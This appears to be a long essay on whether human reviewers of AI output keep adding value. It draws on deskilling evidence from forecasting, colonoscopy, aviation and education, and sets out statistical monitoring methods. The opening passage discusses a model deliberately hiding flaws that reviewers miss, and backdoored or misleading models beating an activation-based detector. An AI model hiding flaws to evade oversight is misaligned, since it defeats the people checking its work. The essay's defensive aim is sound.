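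Reviewers probably catch some kinds of failure far more often than others. Most people would stop an agent that was about to empty their inbox, if the approval prompt made this clear. A deliberately hidden flaw in a long program is much harder to catch, since a model capable of hiding one could choose a flaw that reviewers tend to miss. A reviewer's good record with ordinary bugs is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a hidden flaw.

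Automatic detectors have a similar problem. Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the team's own misleading models. Anyone who keeps a human reviewer as protection against deliberate failures needs to test the reviewer on failures of that kind, for example by planting realistic errors in their normal work.

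## How reviewers lose skill

Leonard Snellman (1977) warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* that a weather forecaster could now get through a shift by accepting the computer guidance and putting it into words for the public: "Not once does he have to use his meteorological knowledge and experience." Snellman, the chief of scientific services in the western region of the US National Weather Service, called this habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. He thought managers encouraged it, since they usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who did so and were right.

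Snellman's evidence was thin, as he partly admitted. The national centre's 30-hour pressure maps, which people drew with the help of computer models, had stopped improving after 1969. He thought this was probably partly because forecasters had begun to contribute less and partly because the models had not improved much since 1966. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly worse over six years and then recovered. He joked that, by the same reasoning, Chicago's forecasts had improved after 1951 because he left the office that year.

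His best evidence came from an experiment in motivation. In December 1975 his staff began sending each western office a weekly table that ranked the offices by how much their rain forecasts improved on the automatic MOS guidance. That winter the region's forecasters issued their best rain probabilities up to then, and they beat the guidance at the longer ranges by more than ever before. One winter is weak evidence, but forecasters who had lost their ability could hardly have recovered it in four months because of a ranking, so they had probably stopped trying.

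Snellman wanted forecasters to stay involved at every forecast range, with local computers on which they could run small models, look up similar past weather and check their own recent scores. Lance Bosart, the meteorologist who had studied the national forecasting contest, took up the argument in 2003. He thought forecasters could stay ahead of improving guidance only if they found ways to keep their skills from deteriorating through disuse, above all the ability to see when the guidance was wrong. He called for detailed, high-quality maps of current surface weather to help them notice when the atmosphere was departing from the models. Neither man had measured how well forecasters did without guidance before and after they came to rely on it.

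### The hardest cases and the least practice

Snellman asked whether a forecaster who accepts the guidance until a crisis can be expected to perform well in one, and compared this to sending an athlete into a big game without practice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, developed the same idea for industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases and, because the machine handles the rest, very little practice.

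An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After months of only watching, a formerly experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and by then their skill has declined. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

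Bainbridge also raised two problems besides forgetting. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The operators of her day had learned by running plants manually, which their successors would never do. She drew on general research about memory and attention, and had few measurements of plant operators whose skills had declined.

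### Three declines that look alike

A reviewer may approve a model's mistake because they have lost the skill to do the task, are paying less attention, or never learned the task. These causes lead to different results when the reviewer has to work without the model.

| Decline | How it arises | Accuracy without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | A skilled person stops practising | Lower than it used to be, even with full effort, until the person has practised again |
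| Reduced attention (automation bias) | A reliable model gives the person little reason to check | Close to normal once the person makes an effort |
| Task never learned | A newcomer trains while the model does the work | Low from the start, although no individual's score has fallen |

An operator who looks only at an office's average performance can easily confuse different causes of decline. The average may fall because newcomers replace experienced staff who retire, even if everyone who stays is as good as ever. It may also fall without any change in skill because software has taken over the easy cases and people now see only the difficult ones.

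Reduced attention can appear within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* compares 1,700 bowel examinations at a Montreal hospital, about half of them done with AI that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. With the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the figures were 39.4% and 40.9%. Doctors don't lose skill within hours, so fatigue from repeated alerts is a more likely explanation for the drop, unless the AI group's later patients happened to have fewer growths.

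### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss also comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to get fewer bowel cancers later.

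Four Polish clinics introduced AI for finding growths during colonoscopies at the end of 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. It left out each clinic's first 100 examinations to allow for doctors getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

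The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the drop was mostly in less dangerous growths.

However, the clinics also became busier between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Including those done with AI, they did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself.

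Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI. This was lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced, although the difference could be chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients could explain why the rate was lower both with and without AI. But the same pattern would appear if doctors had become worse and AI had made up for only part of the loss, so the examinations with AI don't show which explanation is right.

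The fall also varied widely between clinics and doctors. At the two clinics with the highest starting rates it was 12.1 and 8.4 points, and at the other two it works out to about 4 points and 1 point. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the high-scoring clinics may have had an unusually good first period and then returned to normal. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Those five account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

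Even if the AI caused the whole decline, three months is a very short time to forget a skill built over decades. Osmani thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In an experiment that Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited in a letter to the journal, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was helping. They may have been waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching for growths, and that habit could carry over to days when no marks appear. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a study of mammograms in which detection fell when readers expected AI support.

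In another letter titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable explanation. Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths might put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing every part of the bowel wall, which the AI can't do. That division of labour would be sensible only on days with AI. Nobody measured where the Polish doctors directed their attention or how long they looked. In their reply, three of the original team agreed that the study could only generate hypotheses, and they called for carefully designed trials.

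### Norwegian endoscopists after the AI was gone

In a later Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

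| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors look better in the last column, but that advantage disappears after adjusting for differences between patients. Individually, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, roughly as expected from chance.

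Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Doctors who use AI intermittently could keep a habit of waiting for its marks, then gradually lose that habit once the AI is permanently removed. If so, the Polish doctors' performance fell mainly because they were temporarily less attentive, and they kept their underlying ability.

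The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a smaller loss, though. For experienced doctors, its interval includes a fall of about 5 points. Its measure excludes small growths, which AI helps most to find. The trial also reports one average for the whole final phase, which covered over 100 examinations for most of the experienced doctors, so a doctor could have started that phase badly and recovered with practice. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so it can't show whether the less experienced doctors would have improved more without it.

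### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with reliable automation for much longer than reviewers have worked with AI models, and researchers who study pilots distinguish skill at the controls from the mental work of flying. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

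Airline pilots still fly, but they spend much of each flight supervising the automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of that automation. Only two ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots how to move the controls. With neither, the group strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions while approaching the airport area, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, though that difference could be due to chance.

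The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer. All of them had learned to do this in training, but none had kept in practice. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they were only flying by hand, their misses averaged 732 feet. The larger errors suggest that the pilots forgot a step rather than handled the plane clumsily.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when they used the autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew without any help. Their performance on the mental tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was in use. This suggests that pilots can lose skill by paying less attention, because pilots using a flight computer only practise navigation if they follow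 what it is doing. However, the experiment tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how good they used to be.

Skill with the controls may also decline somewhat. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand and concluded that automation erodes fine control. They recommended extra training or more short flights for long-haul crews, who may make only a few flights a month. A sample of 126 can reveal a modest loss that a sample of 16 would miss.

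People who review a model's output need to remember how the task works, keep track of what the model has done and notice when something is wrong. Pilots lose these kinds of skills first, before manual skills, which reviewers rarely need.

### People who learn with AI

Experiments with learners show that people can work productively with AI without learning the task. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

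Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar with 52 programmers in early 2026. Those who learned an unfamiliar software library with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who learned it without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of model-written code most needs. Both experiments tested people soon after they encountered new material, so neither measures the effect of working with AI for years.

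Learning with AI can go well. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six people are too few to settle much, but the difference has a plausible explanation. The AI marks growths that a trainee overlooked, but the trainee still has to steer the camera and decide what each marked growth is, whereas a student whose chatbot solves the whole problem has nothing left to practise.

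### Why the loss stays hidden

While a model works well, its accuracy hides the reviewer's loss of skill. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors, leaving 1% of the final output wrong. A few years later, the model is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the reviewer is badly out of practice and catches none of the errors. The final output is still wrong 1% of the time. An operator who tracks only the final error rate would see no change, although the reviewer's added value has fallen from one percentage point to zero.

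Reviewers don't reliably notice their own loss of skill. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to rate their instrument flying and then to perform five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Presumably they had little recent experience that would have revealed the decline.

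The loss of skill leads to more errors when the model fails. Suppose the reviewer in the example could once do the whole task alone with 90% accuracy, but now only with 80%. If the model is unavailable for 400 cases, the reviewer will make about 80 errors instead of 40. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, made this point about the Polish study to the Science Media Centre, and gave cyber-attacks as one way a hospital could suddenly lose its AI. If many reviewers have relied on the same model for years, they may all be out of practice when it stops working.

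During an outage, people know they have to do the work themselves. If the model instead keeps producing plausible but wrong answers, a reviewer will catch the mistake only if they are paying attention and can recognise it. Experience with the model's ordinary errors may not help much, because serious failures often occur in conditions that neither the model nor the reviewer has seen before.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

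Some skills are no longer worth keeping, such as choosing between two MOS products when averaging them does better. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators and autopilots, and argue that handing part of a job to a tool becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong.

Better guidance does not necessarily make people less skilled. The Weather Prediction Center's forecasters increased their lead over the European model as their guidance improved, and they were still drawing their own rain maps every day. Their record is evidence that people can keep their skill while they work actively with good guidance, but we can infer little from it about reviewers who mostly approve what they see.

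The direct evidence of harm in medicine is also limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, that directly showed clinicians performing worse without AI after using it.

Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting if the tool is good enough and nearly always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors also lose 6 points whenever the AI is off, a clinic still finds more adenomas overall if it uses the AI in more than about 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because exposure to AI may already have made doctors in the comparison groups worse at working without it. If those doctors had lost the full 6 points, the true gain would be only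 2.1 points, and the clinic would have to use the AI in more than about 74% of examinations. A clinic that used it for nearly every patient would find more adenomas in both cases.

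## How an operator can tell that review has stopped helping

A fall in the value reviewers add may not show up in the final error rate, so an operator needs to keep each output from both before and after review, and to know which version was right.

### A scoring procedure

1. Store every output twice, once as the model produced it and once as the reviewer released it. Record the model's version, the reviewer, the time and the reason for any change. Keep the outputs that the reviewer left alone as well.
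2. Establish the right answer, and score both versions against it. If this takes judgement, give the job to someone who doesn't know which version is the reviewer's.
3. Run the best automatic alternative on the same cases, with only the information available at the time. At the Weather Prediction Center, the choice of baseline decided whether forecasters seemed to add anything.
4. Compare the versions case by case. For numbers such as temperatures, calculate the change in average error and the ratio E[ed]/E[d²]. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, count how many errors reviewers corrected and how many they introduced.
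5. Repeat the comparison for each type of case, size of edit and reviewer.

The last step keeps a gain in one place from hiding a loss in another, and reviewers want this detail too. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 50 forecasters, who asked for scores by type of event and for similar past cases they could look up during a shift.

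Splitting the results also makes false findings more likely. If an operator tests 20 reviewers separately, and none of them really helps or harms, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to help or harm at the usual 5% significance level. It is safer to choose the splits in advance and to check any surprising result on new cases.

### A worked example

In an invented example, reviewers check 10,000 outputs from a model and change 500 of them. The operator then installs a better version of the model, and the same reviewers check another 10,000.

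| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review | 9,000 | 9,300 |
| Changed by reviewers | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs made right | 180 | 110 |
| Right outputs made wrong | 150 | 140 |
| Changes that did not affect correctness | 170 | 250 |
| Net gain from review | +30 | −30 |
| Right after review | 9,030 | 9,270 |

The final output was 92.7% right with review, but would have been 93% right without it. An operator who watched only the last row would miss this and be pleased, because the final output had improved from 90.3%.

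A net gain or loss of 30 could be luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, compares the gap with what chance would produce. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the formula:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of wrong outputs that reviewers corrected, and c is the number of correct outputs they made wrong. The test ignores all other outputs, since changing one wrong answer to another doesn't show whether review helps. If each remaining change were as likely to help as to harm, the typical gap between b and c over 330 changes would be √330, or about 18. The first period gives z = 30/√330 ≈ 1.65, and the second gives z = −30/√250 ≈ −1.90.

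Neither result is conclusive by the usual two-sided standard, which requires z to be above 1.96 or below −1.96. The 95% interval for the net gain runs from −6 to 66 outputs in the first period and from −61 to 1 in the second. An operator who had decided beforehand to test only whether review helps could use a one-sided threshold of 1.645, which the first result just passes. But an operator who chooses the direction after seeing the result, testing for benefit when the net is positive and for harm when it is negative, will reach a false conclusion 10% of the time instead of 5% when review has no real effect.

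The evidence that the net effect of review changed between the two periods is stronger than the evidence for an effect in either period alone. The net effect fell by 60 outputs, and the standard error of that difference is √(330 + 250), or about 24, which gives a z of 2.49.

When there are few changed outputs, the choice of formula also matters. Fagerland and colleagues compared five versions of the test in 9,595 artificial situations. The plain formula sometimes gave slightly too many false positives, at most 5.37% instead of 5%. Two popular alternatives, the exact test and a version with a "continuity correction", were so strict that they missed real differences. In a study of 21 children, a lung problem appeared in seven after a transplant and disappeared in one. The p-value for this change is 0.034 with the plain formula, 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with the mid-p test, a compromise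 that Fagerland and colleagues recommend. The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their comparison.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose that in truth 55% of the changes that affect correctness are helpful and 45% are harmful. The number of such changes that an operator needs, to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided 5% test, is

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

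With p = 0.55, n is about 620 (or about 780 for a two-sided test). Only 3.3% of outputs in the first period counted towards this total, so the operator would need nearly 19,000 outputs. The 330 cases in the example give only about a 57% chance of detecting a split of this size. A more lopsided split takes far fewer cases to detect, about 150 for 60:40.

A result that is not statistically significant is therefore poor evidence that review makes no difference, because the operator may not have waited long enough to detect one.

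These calculations also assume that each change is independent of the others, but mistakes often come in clusters, like the errors in successive forecasts for one hurricane. If a reviewer misreads a rule and spoils 40 outputs in the same way, McNemar's test counts that as 40 pieces of evidence. If changes come in batches of m, and the results of two changes in the same batch have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the net gain is larger by a factor of about

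1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 330 cases then provide about as much information as 118 independent cases, and z falls from 1.65 to 0.99. Even for the change between periods, z falls from 2.49 to 1.49, so that change could also be due to chance.

An operator can allow for this by resampling. Software draws whole days or whole reviewers at random from the record, with repeats, and recalculates the net gain. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the net gain is. If the record covers only a few reviewers or storms, the spread will rightly be wide, however many outputs each one contributed.

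### When some errors cost more

Counting outputs gives every error the same weight. In the first period, reviewers corrected 180 errors and introduced 150, so review did harm overall if the introduced errors were, on average, more than 1.2 times as bad as the corrected ones.

Counting the cost of each error can also change the verdict on the second period. Suppose ten of the 110 errors reviewers corrected would have cost $5,000 each and the other 100 would have cost $20 each, while each of the 140 errors they introduced cost $100. Suppose too that checking each output cost 50 cents in reviewer time. The corrections saved $52,000, while the new errors cost $14,000 and the reviewers' time cost $5,000. Review saved a net $33,000, even though it made the output less accurate.

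That conclusion rests on ten cases out of 10,000. Review would still have paid for itself with four expensive errors, but not with three. An operator who relies on costs should therefore set them before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to choose costs that justify whatever the organisation already does. The operator should also collect the rare, expensive cases over a longer period than the ordinary ones.

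### Watching for a change

A yearly comparison may reveal a problem only many months after it began, while one over a shorter period reveals it sooner but is noisier. For example, the US National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-18* (2026) announced that its model verification website would drop many charts of skill over the last 31 days and keep those covering 90 days.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids a fixed window by updating after every case. Hospitals use these charts to monitor surgeons. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the rule for detecting deterioration:

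new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + W)

W, the amount each result adds to the score, is positive after a bad result and negative after a good one. Its size depends on how much more or less likely the result would be if performance had got worse. If an operator wants to know when the split between corrected and spoiled outputs has gone from 55:45 to 45:55, the two values of W are equal and opposite, so the chart reduces to counting. The score rises by one when a reviewer spoils a right output and falls by one when a reviewer corrects a wrong one, but never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a set limit.

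The CUSUM's floor at zero stops a long good run from hiding a later bad one. On a plain running total, a reviewer who was 60 corrections ahead could introduce 60 more errors than they fixed before the total showed a loss. In simulations, Steiner and Woodall (2016, *Debate*) found that a CUSUM detected changes in surgical results much better than such a running plot.

A low limit detects real changes quickly but also causes more false alarms. The averages below are for the counting chart and are measured in outputs whose correctness changed.

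| Alarm limit | Cases between false alarms, if review still helps 55:45 | Cases until an alarm, once review harms 55:45 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 254 | 61 |
| 15 | 911 | 107 |
| 20 | 2,790 | 156 |

At the rates in the worked example, a limit of 15 gives a false alarm about every 28,000 outputs and detects the real change after about 4,300. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested alarm limits on medical risk models, advises operators to choose an acceptable false alarm rate in advance, set the limit using data from their own population, and set it again when that population changes. It does not recommend a default limit.

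An alarm is only a reason to investigate. A batch of identical mistakes or a run of difficult cases can set one off. Cordier and colleagues account for difficult cases by giving each patient an expected risk, so a complication raises the score less in a very sick patient than in a healthy one. An operator could do the same with a measure of how hard each output is to check. After an alarm, the chart restarts from zero.

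### Every update restarts the question

Across both periods of the worked example, reviewers made 290 corrections and 290 new errors. Combining the periods makes review look as if it had no net effect, even though it may have helped with the old model and done harm with the new one. Results from the old model are weak evidence of whether reviewers improve on its replacement.

An operator may not know that the model has changed. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point out that a vendor's update creates a new version even if the product keeps its name. They discuss models that grade the output of other medical AI systems, where small changes can matter a great deal. In one audit of software that writes doctors' notes, a new instruction to the grading model raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The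 stored record should therefore include the model's instructions and settings as well as its name.

Frequent updates make the sample-size problem worse. If a new version arrives every 5,000 outputs, each version yields perhaps 150 informative cases, far short of 620. The operator can measure a new version's accuracy by running it on stored cases, but that doesn't show how reviewers would edit its output. To find that out, reviewers have to check a sample of the new output, preferably before release.

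Indirect signs can suggest where to look first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that hospitals check for clusters of overrides and changes in how long staff take to deal with the AI's output, regularly and after each update. But a rise in overrides doesn't show whether the staff or the AI was right.

### Planting errors with known answers

Operators often find out late, or never, whether reviewed work was correct, but they can still measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some. Many airports do this with the officers who search X-ray images of baggage. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1–4% of them. An officer who presses the alarm button learns at once whether the item was planted, and if it was, checks the X-ray again without it.

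How well reviewers catch planted errors partly reflects how well they detect real ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 security officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found 79% of the real items, and an officer whose hit rate on the planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item.

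Each officer had to see many planted images, though. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between officers' scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 planted images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, but decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any officer saw in that period. The number rose because by then officers were finding most of the planted items, so their scores hardly differed. An estimate of a single reviewer's catch rate is also rough. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%.

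Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, officers judged 34% of a sample of planted images unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying where no attacker would leave it. The problem was far more common with loose items in a tray (65%) than with bags (8%). In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers studied one fault, items lying at an odd angle to everything around them. They estimated that without it officers would have missed 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%. The effect was small, but hit rates at Buser and colleagues' airport were still higher on planted images than in the covert tests. A catch rate from planted errors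 is best treated as an upper estimate of the rate for real ones.

Planting errors also changes the behaviour that the operator wants to measure, because people miss more of what they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. A reviewer who sees planted errors every day may be more alert than one who doesn't, which helps as long as the planting continues. Planting can also lead to more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites earlier experiments that tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. The only one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, had this effect.

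A reviewer's added value depends on false alarms as well as the catch rate. Suppose reviewers catch and correct 60% of a model's errors but also spoil 1% of its right outputs. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, they correct 1.2% of all outputs and spoil 0.98%, a small net gain. If the model improves until it is wrong 1% of the time, they correct 0.6% and spoil 0.99%, so review does harm even though the catch rate is the same. The break-even point is a model error rate of about 1.6%. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, and an operator without such data can't do this calculation. An operator can collect it by mixing in outputs that are known to be right and counting how many of them reviewers change.

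### Blind second review

A second person or a panel can judge whether an output was better before or after review. To measure added value, they need to compare only the outputs that reviewers changed, which would be 500 of the 10,000 in the worked example. They should see the two versions unlabelled and in random order. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a reason for this blinding from a mammogram study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

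They also recommend checking a random sample of the cases that raised no concern, including those on which the model and the clinicians agreed, to estimate how many errors both missed. A high rate of agreement can't replace this check, because a reviewer who passes all five unsafe notes in a batch of 100 and wrongly rejects five safe ones still gives the right verdict on 90.

Second reviewers also make mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that when three urologists applied the same guidelines to transcripts of the same consultations, they showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Random mistakes of this kind move the measured split closer to even. If a panel picks the better version 80% of the time, a true split of 55:45 looks like 53:47, and the operator needs about 1,700 informative cases to detect it instead of 620. Shared mistakes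 are more serious because adding cases doesn't correct them. If the panel and the first reviewer hold the same false belief, the panel will score the resulting errors as corrections.

### Releasing some outputs without review

An operator can also release a random sample of outputs without review and compare their consequences, such as complaints or failed orders, with those of the reviewed outputs. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

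Random assignment also gets around what statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a file, nobody learns whether the deletion would have done harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software alone blocks 2% of all actions and lets through another 1% that do harm. In the group with human review, people and software together block 5% and let through 0.4% that do harm. The groups are alike on average, so review stopped harmful actions amounting to 0.6% of the total. It also added blocks amounting to 3%, so the other 2.4% must have been harmless. Review therefore increased the share of wrong decisions by 1.8 percentage points, and the operator can work this out without knowing which blocked actions were harmful. Whether review was still worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to allow a harmful action than to block a harmless one.

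Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same reasoning in a trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw a computer's risk assessment in about half of roughly 1,900 cases, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the computer's recommendation in 30% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 25% where the judge had. Showing it did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong. The computer did not decide any cases alone in the trial, but the researchers could still calculate limits on how well it would have done. For two of the three outcomes, failure to appear in court and new violent crime, it would have made significantly more wrong decisions than the judge, so frequent overrides can be a sign that the person is better than the model.

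Random release needs far more outputs than a paired comparison, because the two groups contain different cases. If a tenth of outputs are wrong, detecting the gain from a 55:45 split would take about 100,000 outputs in each group, compared with about 19,000 when both versions of every output can be scored. Random release is also acceptable only where mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. That rules out releasing unchecked diagnoses in a hospital, the kind of setting where people most want to know whether review works.

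### Better model or worse reviewer

When added value falls, either the model has improved or the reviewers have got worse. In the worked example, before the update, reviewers corrected 180 of the model's 1,000 errors (18%) and spoiled 150 of its 9,000 correct outputs (1.7%), for a net gain of 30. At the same rates after the update, they would have corrected 126 of the remaining 700 errors and spoiled 155 of the 9,300 correct outputs, for a net loss of 29. The actual net loss was 30, so the model's improvement explains almost all of the change, without any decline in the reviewers.

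This calculation is only suggestive, because the errors that remain after a model update may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who is as good as ever could catch a smaller share of them. To tell whether the reviewers have become worse or the errors harder, the operator needs to test reviewers on the same cases before and after the update.

The simplest way to tell is to keep a fixed set of cases with known answers and have reviewers work through some of them every few months without the model. The operator runs each new version of the model on the same set. These invented results show how to read the scores.

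| | Model alone | Reviewers alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 80% | 75% | |
| Later test, case A | 86% | 75% | The model improved |
| Later test, case B | 80% | 68% | The reviewers declined |
| Later test, case C | 86% | 68% | Both |

Reviewers can also check the old model's stored output on the fixed set. If they still improve the old output as much as they used to, but no longer improve the new model's output, the new model has overtaken them.

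A single reviewer's score on 200 cases is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, so small declines can be detected only in the combined scores of a group. Reviewers also remember cases, which can raise their scores. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the hit rate rose over the four years. The researchers could not tell whether officers had become better at finding threats or had come to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. An operator can reduce this problem by dividing the cases into several sets of equal difficulty and using each set rarely.

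A fixed set also gradually stops resembling current work. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise pairing it with fresh cases that clinicians have reviewed. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a statistical method for distinguishing a change in an AI system from a change in the model that grades it. The method relies on a similar set of human-labelled cases, which the paper says need periodic renewal because people's standard for a good answer can shift.

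Reviewers usually try harder when they know they are being tested. The fixed set therefore measures their ability, while errors planted in their normal work measure how well they review day to day. If scores on the fixed set hold steady but reviewers catch fewer planted errors of the same difficulty, they have kept the skill and are paying less attention.

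## What operators can do when review stops helping

In the worked example, reviewing the updated model's outputs reduced the number of correct ones by 30 in every 10,000. If further cases confirm the loss, the operator could end the review, which would also save the reviewers' time. But smaller changes may be enough. If edits go in the right direction but too far, software can apply only part of each one. If the harm comes from one type of case, reviewers can leave those outputs unedited, as forecasters in Australia's Northern Territory did with dry-season temperatures.

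Beyond such repairs an operator has five main choices, and can combine them.

| Choice | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| End routine review | Saves time and stops harmful edits | Nobody catches a rare disaster or notices the model getting worse |
| Review only the cases where people do better | Keeps the useful edits | The rule for choosing cases goes out of date when the model changes |
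| Have people judge before they see the model's answer | Keeps their errors separate from the model's | Takes longer, and people may cling to their first answer |
| Move people to choosing models, setting limits and advising users | Applies one expert decision to many cases | One bad decision also affects many cases |
| Have people practise without the model | Keeps them able to take over | Costs time, and may still leave them less accurate than the model |

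### Montana's unedited forecasts

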